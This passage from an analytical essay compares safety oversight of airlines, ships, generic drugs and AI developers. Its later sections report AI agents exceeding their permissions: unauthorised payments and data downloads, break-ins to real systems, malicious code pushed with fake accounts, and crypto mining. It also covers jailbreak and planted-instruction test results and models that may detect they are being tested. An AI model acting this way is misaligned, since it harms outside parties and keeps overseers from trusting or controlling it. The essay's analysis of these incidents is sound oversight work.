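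These studies measure money. Evidence on safety is weaker. The FAA says that it has seen "tangible improvements" in oversight since the programme began, but its description of the programme gives no before-and-after figures. ICAO does publish scores, and they show much more progress in some parts of the job than in others:

| Average score, % | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
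|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Surveillance of operators | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Correcting safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

West and Central African countries now score above the world average on aviation law but far below it on correcting safety problems, the element that passengers' lives most directly depend on. A parliament can pass a model aviation law in a year, but making an airline fix its aircraft takes inspectors who know the aircraft and a government that will support them when they ground it.

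ICAO also compared successive audits of the same countries. The score rose in 50 of the 89 repeat audits, by an average of 21 points, and fell in the other 39 (44%), by an average of 15. ICAO reads this as evidence that its programme works, but the declines count against that reading, and a country whose last audit went unusually badly will tend to do better next time anyway. Regulators lose experienced staff to better-paid jobs, and their oversight can weaken once the auditors have gone.

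Countries with higher audit scores seem to have fewer accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that ICAO had found this correlation using audits completed by 2010. The correlation supports using the scores to rank countries before an accident, but richer countries have both better regulators and better airports, so we cannot infer from it how many accidents an audit prevents. ICAO also cites the number of fatal accidents since 1999, which is far below what the lowest rate of the previous 25 years would imply. But ICAO partly credits better technology for this, and that technology would have arrived without audits.

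### Thailand's nine years in Category 2

In 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern, its most serious kind of warning, about Thailand. Thai airlines had grown faster than the agency supervising them. According to The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights*, the regulator had too few qualified flight inspectors, especially for the types of aircraft that Thai airlines used, and gaps in the law limited its power to enforce the rules. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2.

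Thailand replaced its old aviation department with a new Civil Aviation Authority (CAAT) that October. CAAT then required airlines that flew abroad to requalify for their operating certificates, and in September 2017 it barred about a dozen of them from international flights until they did. ICAO withdrew its warning the following month. According to VnExpress' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*, Thailand hoped to satisfy the FAA as well by 2018.

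Thailand did not regain Category 1 status until 2025. CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* describes the last stage. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and listed 36 faults. (News reports give the same number for 2015, so somebody may have mixed up the two.) CAAT revised its regulations and worked with the industry to correct the faults. The FAA's team returned on 10–12 March 2025, and the FAA announced the upgrade on 22 April.

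Thailand satisfied ICAO in about two years but took more than nine to satisfy the FAA, partly because ICAO's warning concerned a particular failing, whereas the FAA requires a pass on all eight elements. The pandemic also caused delays. But the FAA had much less leverage over Thailand. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* reports that Thai Airways had dropped its loss-making American flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them after the upgrade. Flights to Japan and South Korea mattered more because Thailand's economy depends partly on Asian tourists.

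If the size of the lost market matters, countries whose airlines already flew to the United States should have recovered faster. Mostly they did:

| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 | Own airlines' US flights when downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | August 2001 | December 2001 | Under 4 months | Many |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months | Several |
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | Over 6 years | Many |
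| Indonesia | April 2007 | August 2016 | Over 9 years | None |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | Over 9 years | None |

The Philippines is the exception, because its government took six years even though Philippine Airlines badly needed its American routes. Wanting access is evidently not enough if a country cannot find or pay the inspectors.

South Korea had also started its reforms earlier than the table suggests. A Korean Air crash on Guam killed 228 people in 1997, and the airline lost two cargo aircraft in 1999. Delta Air Lines suspended its codeshare with Korean Air in April 1999. Korean Air then hired a Delta veteran to run its flight operations, changed how it trained and promoted pilots, and raised its English requirements. All this began before the FAA's downgrade, so Delta, a commercial partner, probably deserves more credit for Korean Air's recovery than the FAA does.

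These dates don't measure safety directly. Thailand's new rating means its regulator now meets the international standard. Thai airlines had too few fatal accidents before or after 2015 for anyone to detect a change. Category 2 had never stopped American airlines from flying to Bangkok, although CAAT presented United's return there in October 2025 as a sign of confidence in Thai standards.

### Ships that choose their own regulator

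An airline with a weak regulator generally has to wait for its government to improve, but a shipowner can register a ship in another country. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, has the main legal duty to keep it safe, and many countries will register foreign-owned ships for a fee. Critics call these registries flags of convenience, because an owner can choose one for its low taxes, cheap crews or lax rules. A registry that becomes stricter may therefore lose customers. The three largest, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

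In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, lost its steering off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments had no authority over the ship, and in 1982 they began to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports, known as port state control, under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and members can ban ships they repeatedly detain. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's ports.

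The Paris group also ranks flags by their ships' detentions over three years. Its benchmark is a detention in 7% of inspections, and it allows for luck. A flag with *N* inspections goes on the black list if it has more detentions than

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)

and on the white list if it has fewer than the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus. With 100 inspections, a flag needs at least 12 detentions for the black list and at most 2 for the white list. With 1,000 inspections the limits are 84 and 56. Everything in between is grey. The formula deals sensibly with the problem that made it so hard to rank American airlines by their crashes, because a flag with few inspections has to be very good or very bad before it gets a label.

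By this measure, flags of convenience differ widely. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent years on the white list with Denmark and Norway, while Togo, Tanzania and Comoros have been on the black list. In the late 2010s, inspectors detained Danish-flagged ships in 1–2% of inspections and ships flagged in Togo and Comoros in more than 10%. The flag itself accounts for only part of this gap, because old ships are concentrated under the worst flags and inspectors may search harder when they expect to find problems. Still, anyone can look up the ranking before an accident happens, which is rarely possible in the industries covered so far.

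Inspections also affect owners' costs. A ship with a clean record, a good flag and a well-run management company can go two years or more between routine inspections in the region, while a high-risk ship can go only about six months. Every inspection risks a delay that may cost tens of thousands of dollars a day. Large registries have therefore had a commercial reason to expel ships that worsen their average record, though one might expect competition among flags to give them a reason to keep such ships.

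Inspections seem to improve individual ships too. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, used Swedish records and found that ships had less than half as many faults at their next inspection. The drop probably overstates the lasting benefit, since owners had to repair the faults found the first time and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more normal one.

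The system depends on ships coming into port. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, an ageing tanker registered in the Bahamas, was passing Spain on its way to Asia when its hull failed. It spilled about 60,000 tonnes of oil along the coast. The ship had valid certificates from a respected American inspection company, but Spain had not had a chance to check them because the ship was not calling at a Spanish port.

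### The tankers that left

Since 2022 hundreds of tankers have worked routes that avoid such ports. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil. From December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies also forbade their companies to ship or insure Russian crude for other buyers if it sold for more than $60 a barrel. Those companies included most of the mutual insurers that together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and set their own requirements for a ship's condition. Traders responded by buying old tankers through companies with hidden owners and sailing them without Western insurance. Ships already carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil worked the same way.

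A tanker that loads in Russia and unloads in India or China never has to enter a western European port. The Paris group suspended Russia in 2022. Other regional agreements still provide for inspections at both ends of the voyage, but the governments there want the oil trade to continue. Many crews turn off their tracking signals or transfer cargo at sea. As the big registries expelled these tankers, their owners moved them to the flags of countries such as Gabon, Cameroon and Comoros, and some claimed false registrations.

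In May 2023 the *Pablo*, a 26-year-old tanker flying Gabon's flag, exploded off Malaysia, and three of its crew went missing. The spill could have been very large if the ship had not just delivered its cargo. Malaysia could not find an insurer to pay for removing the wreck.

By the end of 2025 the EU had barred nearly 600 of these tankers from its ports. This penalty, severe for an ordinary ship, is mild for one that was already avoiding those ports. The law of the sea limits what else a coastal country can do, because ships have a right to pass through its waters. A ship without a valid flag loses much of this protection, and Estonia and France have since boarded tankers they suspected of having none.

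The sanctions on Russia show what can happen when an operator excluded from one market can work in another. Before 2022, a shipowner who lost access to Western ports and insurers lost most of the market. Sanctions created a second market large enough to keep shipowners in business, and the ships in it now have less supervision than before. This is not a fair test of safety rules, because Western governments were trying to reduce Russia's income, not to make shipping safer.

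### Why the cheapest medicine wins

A badly made tablet is harder for regulators to spot than a rusty hull, because it usually looks the same as a good one. The patient may never learn why it did not work.

Ball blames the design of the American market for generic drugs. Since 1984 a company has been able to sell a copy of an existing drug by showing that it is equivalent to the original. Buyers then treat all approved copies as equally good. Suppose a careful factory can make a bottle of tablets for $1.00 and a careless one can make it for $0.80. If the careless factory charges $0.95, a hospital that cannot tell the two products apart will always buy the cheaper one, even if it would have paid $1.20 for the better one. The careful factory must then cut its costs or leave the market, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

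Independent tests support part of this account. Clark-Joseph (2026), in *Poisoned Pills*, told a Senate committee about tests of 25 essential drugs from 359 suppliers for the American military. The laboratory, Valisure, rated 72% of the suppliers green and 15% red. Of 12 suppliers of tacrolimus, which stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ, it rated four green, four yellow and four red. Prices did not correlate with quality. Clark-Joseph co-founded Valisure and would gain if buyers had to pay for tests, but the lack of correlation is what one would expect if good manufacturers cannot prove that their drugs are worth a higher price. A buyer with the test results could therefore often choose a better drug without spending more.

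People seem willing to use such information. In the experiment in which consumers and pharmacists favoured American-made drugs, Ball's team also tried labels with a rating of up to five stars. People then preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one. But the experiment involved no real purchases, and an insurer or pharmacy chain usually chooses the manufacturer. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, already refuses to buy certain generics without an independent test, which is probably a better model than asking patients to compare ratings.

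### Inspectors who do not call ahead

Without product tests, buyers depend on the FDA's factory inspections. The FDA has usually given Indian plants long notice of these inspections. It did the same in China, but gave American plants little or no notice. Inspectors travelling abroad needed visas and transport and, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022), escorts in some economic zones. These difficulties were real, but the long notice gave dishonest plants time to clean up, rewrite records and give time off to employees who might talk to inspectors.

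Ball and colleagues compared announced and unannounced visits using data from a pilot programme that the FDA began in India in 2022. At the same plants, the odds of the worst grade, which means the FDA considers official action necessary, were nearly 250% higher when inspectors arrived without warning.

The 3.5 figure applies to the odds of the worst grade, not its probability. If 10% of announced inspections ended in the worst grade, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 9 for surprise inspections, or a probability of 28%. On that assumption, roughly two in three of the plants that got the worst grade in a surprise inspection would have avoided it with notice.

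Comparing each plant with itself is a strong design because it rules out that surprise visits went to worse plants, though the plants could still have become worse between visits. The pilot started just after the pandemic, when the FDA had paused most inspections. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports an analysis suggesting that this pause harmed quality. The FDA may also have picked plants for surprise visits because it had recently heard something bad about them. Either could explain some of the 250%, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it, given how many inspectors have caught Indian plants destroying documents.

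In May 2025 the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad and called the old practice a "double standard", but it has limited staff for the job. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in fiscal year 2023. That was 36% fewer than in 2019, and GAO says the FDA partly attributed the drop to a shortage of investigators.

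#### Good drugs for strict countries

Even a strict inspection protects only customers in the country that sends the inspector. A manufacturer can run one production line for the United States and a cheaper one for other countries, or send a batch of doubtful quality where nobody will test it. India's rules allowed this kind of unequal protection by requiring laboratory tests of exported cough syrup but not of syrup for Indian children, such as Coldrif.

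In *Poor Quality Drugs and Global Trade*, Bate, Jin and colleagues (2014) tested 1,470 samples of antibiotics and tuberculosis drugs labelled as made in India and bought in Africa, India and five middle-income countries elsewhere. About 11% failed a basic test of the active ingredient. Underdosed samples were more likely to turn up among unregistered products in Africa than in India or the other countries, even when the researchers compared the same drug from the same manufacturer. The researchers suspected that manufacturers or exporters were matching quality to the destination. A few samples may have been fakes with a real company's name on them, but a counterfeiter would more often leave out the drug altogether than put in too little.

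So a company can be careful in work that a strict regulator checks and careless in the rest. This makes it hard to rank companies by how careful they are, and it gives reason to doubt that strict countries' standards will spread by themselves. Those standards spread furthest where working to two standards costs more than meeting the higher one throughout. An airline with a single fleet and a single group of pilots gains little from keeping a second, laxer set of procedures for domestic flights, but a drug company can very cheaply keep batches for different markets separate.

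### When exclusion works

Banning operators from a market pushes them to improve only if they value access to it. The EU banned every Nepali airline in 2013, and in January 2023 one of them, Yeti Airlines, crashed an airliner on a domestic flight, killing all 72 people on board. The ban may have protected passengers in Europe, but Yeti's business was flying between Nepali towns, and it could keep operating indefinitely without access to Europe. Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines mostly served other markets, took 20 years to get off the EU's list of banned airlines.

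Exclusion also works only if the country can manage without the operator. In 2023 FDA inspectors found that employees at a plant belonging to Intas Pharmaceuticals in India had poured acid over quality records. The plant was one of only two suppliers of cisplatin, an important cancer drug, to the United States, and its failure led to a shortage that lasted for months. Schulman and Kellermann, in a 2026 article that Clark-Joseph submitted with the testimony, say that fear of shortages has led the FDA to let some companies ship drugs from plants it had already banned. Such exceptions show other sole suppliers that they are unlikely to be shut out. Clark-Joseph answers that recalls of contaminated blood-pressure drugs did not noticeably change prices or volumes. Those drugs had many other manufacturers, so the two examples do not really conflict, but they show that buyers who want to be strict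 must first keep several suppliers in business.

Inspectors need to see how an operator behaves on an ordinary day. The results from India suggest that manufacturers can hide a lot when they know an inspection is coming, and INPO's scheduled visits had missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. ICAO and the FAA also arrange most of their assessments of regulators in advance. This is a bigger weakness when they are checking whether a country's inspectors do their jobs than when they are checking whether it has enough qualified ones, since a government cannot train inspectors in the month before a visit.

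Operators that want to improve may also need help. The European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) mentions technical assistance to other countries alongside the bans, and ICAO allows small states to hand some of their oversight to a regional body that can afford specialists. Korean Air was able to hire an experienced manager from the airline that had dropped it. Threatening a poor regulator without offering any such help may lead to a new aviation law but little other change.

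The most serious objection is that exclusion may just move the danger. Suppose 100 poorly run ships each have a 2% chance of a major spill every year, so two spills a year are expected. A group of ports bans them until they improve. The ships that improve cut their risk to 0.5%, while the others move to ports without inspection, where their maintenance gets worse and their risk rises to 4%. If 30 ships leave, the expected number of spills falls to 1.55 a year. If 50 leave, it rises to 2.25. The ban increases expected spills overall if more than about 43% of the ships leave.

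The ports that imposed the ban would see only the improved ships and could honestly report a success. Anyone judging such a rule therefore has to count accidents everywhere, including in places that publish no statistics. The objection is weakest for airlines, because a carrier that wants to serve Paris or New York cannot substitute another city. It is strongest for oil tankers and medicines, whose owners and manufacturers can usually find a less demanding buyer. Fewer ships would leave if more ports joined the ban or if owners could get cheap loans for repairs.

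## The record of AI developers so far

Outsiders have begun to grade AI developers in public, though the industry has nothing like INPO's private grades. The most detailed ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year and now covers nine companies. Accident records are much less detailed and depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish. No AI system has yet caused a disaster like Chernobyl or Bhopal.

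### Grades for nine companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators. These include whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects employees who report problems. Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports, and the rest from a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers, six academics and the founder of an advocacy group, then graded the companies in six areas. The institute averaged the results:

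| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Current harms | Preparation for extreme risks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | No |
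| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

One passage of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but a C is consistent with how the institute rounded the other scores. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, makes Grok. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, while Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta. The clearest division is therefore between the top three companies and the rest. Even the top three did badly on extreme risks, and reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy, so they are careful only by comparison. In the earlier five-operator example, when this was true of the careful operators, making them safer did more good than halving the risk at the others.

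The ranking partly measures openness. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company that hides good practice from one that has none, and that it must take official statements as true. It could not judge how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The four companies that ignored the survey ranked last. But openness doesn't explain the whole order. If we convert the published grades back into numbers and leave out the ten indicators on information sharing, the top four companies stay in the same order and the same three come last. Secrecy may still have lowered their grades in the other areas.

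The institute also campaigns for strong action against extreme AI risks. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and adapt, and argues that its customers can add the safety controls they need. This complaint is reasonable for some indicators, since a company has less control over a model that runs on other people's computers, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

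Direct tests of the models depend less on what companies disclose. On the academic safety benchmarks that the institute used, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best, DeepSeek's and Mistral's did much worse, and Alibaba's did better than reviewers expected. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common method of getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, and the American models with 8%. DeepSeek's agents were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.)

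These figures are true rates, because the testers gave every model the same requests. The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the academic benchmarks show the same pattern. Such tests mostly measure whether a model resists people who want to misuse it. They show much less about how an agent behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and some of the worst behaviour of that kind has come from agents made by the top-ranked companies.

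### Accidents at both ends of the ranking

In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The institute cites an estimate of about 3 million images in less than two weeks, some 23,000 of them showing children. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later it announced restrictions, which reporters found incomplete. Google and OpenAI also offered image generators, and the institute lists no comparable incident at either. Grok had already caused a scandal in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

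Comparing the grades with the accidents is partly circular, so it is weaker evidence for the rate claim than it looks. The institute added an indicator for major safety incidents in this edition, and reviewers cited the Grok images when they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms. Without the current harms grade, xAI would rise from seventh to about fifth. The previous edition is a fairer comparison because it was published in December 2025, just before most of the images appeared. xAI got a D in that edition and ranked fourth. Someone relying on it would have expected more trouble at xAI than at the top three companies, but not more than at Meta or the Chinese developers.

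Other companies with low grades had less serious failures. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. Hackers stole source code and training data from Mistral. At Alibaba, an experimental agent probed internal networks during training and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described it in a paper.

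The accidents linked to the highly graded companies include many more deaths, although the companies' part in them is disputed. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides and an overdose that they blame on ChatGPT. Google has settled several similar cases over chatbots made by Character.AI, which it says is a separate company. Eight months before a mass shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's account but did not tell the police. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended doing so. OpenAI's chief executive later apologised. Press reports suggested that Anthropic's model Claude, as part of a military targeting system, may have had a role in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 175 people. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this.

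In the Tumbler Ridge case, as at Three Mile Island and Bhopal, people inside the organisation reported a danger and nobody followed through on the report. In all three cases, the warning is easier to pick out in hindsight.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of what it calls misalignment, in which its models did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then decided the money was effectively abandoned. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without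 permission.

That website may be the Australian portal described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached the portal, which holds data from the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

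OpenAI did not find all of these cases itself. In September, outside researchers reported that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to Gizmodo, OpenAI then said publicly that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such incidents. Less than two weeks later, it published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework.

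Anthropic has had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside company had built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access.

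The most disturbing case occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI says that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of 43 runs included unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

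Both sets of tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so they don't show how often customers would see such behaviour. AISI had also deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does. But a safeguard that blocks hacking requests does not change what the model is inclined to do. AISI's follow-up experiments also make the test setting a less likely explanation for the behaviour, because telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

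Newer Claude models attacked less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. The newer models' outputs mentioned being in a test more often. If detecting the test changed their behaviour, AI evaluators have the same problem as the FDA inspectors who gave Indian drug factories weeks of notice. However, nobody has yet found a reliable equivalent of an unannounced inspection, in which a model would not detect that it was being tested.

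Anthropic at first explained some of its incidents much as the nuclear industry had explained Fukushima. In a letter to Congress, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company later retracted that claim. A configuration mistake explains how Claude reached real systems, but it explains less well why a model keeps attacking after it has evidence that the systems are real.

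### Who reports, who has capable agents and who has users

Counting published incidents makes the AI developers that disclose the most look the most dangerous. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has catalogued 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' wishes. Of the 24 that it took from public documents, 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes about its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that companies may have had much worse incidents that they missed or did not report. Polio vaccine makers in 1955 likewise looked safer if they did not disclose the lots they had discarded.

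The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three break-ins. It then learned that the search had missed some records, and found a fourth. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Nobody knows what a search of that size would find at xAI or DeepSeek, just as nobody knew how many alarms were lit at American reactors other than Three Mile Island.

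METR found that none of the 44 agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that successfully hid the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information for incident investigators, who could look for causes in agents' tool use and written reasoning. Such records are useful only if companies keep them and let others see them.

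Accidents also depend on capability, because an agent has to be good at hacking before it can break into a company by accident. The top three companies make the most capable models, so they encounter such problems first, whether or not they take more care than the rest. In Alibaba's cryptocurrency episode, a fairly small model misbehaved in a similar way, though it did much less damage than a stronger one might have.

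The number of harms to chatbot users depends mostly on the number of users. ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, so we should expect OpenAI to face more lawsuits than a smaller rival with the same safeguards. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate rates from these lawsuits, such as the number of conversations about suicide at each company and how many of them went badly.

The Grok images are the best single piece of evidence that a less careful AI developer has a higher accident rate. Outsiders could see them without xAI's help, which removes most of the reporting problem, and Grok had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so heavier use is unlikely to explain them. But one scandal, like one plane crash, is weak evidence of a rate.

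### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, the company with the best grade, has also let outsiders examine its claims most closely. It publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, considers several dangers, including that a model might work against the company or its users in a high-stakes setting. The security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also disclosed that its filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

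In October, METR published a short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

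Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their review was critical enough that the veto is less of a concern than it would be for a favourable one.

A developer that is safe because its models are still too weak to do much harm cannot expect to stay safe as it makes them stronger, whereas an airline that has avoided fatal crashes by training its pilots well can expect to stay safe as it grows. If METR is right, Anthropic's record up to July 2026 is hardly evidence that its safety practices would prevent a catastrophe with a more powerful model.

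METR had more access for its next review, on the risk that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. In May it had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. AI developers can still decide for themselves what counts as a warning, and Anthropic had revised that threshold between its two reports.

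METR has also studied other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws on a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. These are the top four companies in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, and the companies that outsiders know least about have so far been examined the least.

### Frameworks that spread and pledges that weakened

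The timing claim depends on whether less careful companies adopt good practices, and the easiest practice to trace is the safety framework. In this document, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards, or to stop until it has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised to publish frameworks. Meta and xAI did so in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

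Frameworks took 17 months to spread to five companies, which is quick by drug industry standards, but then stopped spreading. By June 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework, although Z.ai and Mistral had promised one in 2024.

It is also easier to copy a framework than to do the work it describes. Some African countries passed good aviation laws but could not make airlines fix their aircraft. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, few AI developers' frameworks contain measurable thresholds. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and xAI has no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a threshold.

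AI developers have weakened the strongest promise in their early frameworks, which was to pause. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", the Future of Life Institute reports.

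One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, before Anthropic changed its policy. Still, if each company's promise depends on what its competitors do, one careless competitor with a powerful model can release all the others from their promises. The least careful company's standards can then spread to the most careful one, which is the reverse of what INPO was set up to achieve.

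Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary flexibility. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that this "race to the top" works much better if the company is at the frontier. A company that paused alone would lose that influence. As evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, he cites its support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons and its delay in releasing a powerful model.

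Competitors did copy Anthropic's early framework, which gives this argument some support. But the argument justifies almost anything that keeps a company ahead, and it is least convincing for the promise to pause, which was valuable only because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. In mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. That condition is sensible for an agreement, but none of them offered to slow or pause first.

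Changes inside companies are harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written news summary. Spreading safety work across a company can strengthen it or leave nobody responsible for it.

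The law has begun to push in the other direction. The institute found that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and includes a process for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. European rules also apply to foreign developers that want to sell in Europe.

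### Industry bodies and accords

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to INPO. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Members share information about threats and weaknesses, and the forum publishes advice on testing models. Unlike INPO, it doesn't send inspectors to its members or grade them in front of each other's chief executives. None of these six companies is among the three that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades, so the forum also lacks the operators that a peer group would most need to influence.

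Outside inspection is still weak even at the leading companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of audit. The first is about the best that happens now, and relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second, in which auditors would get much more access to non-public information and examine the whole organisation. The highest level would rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

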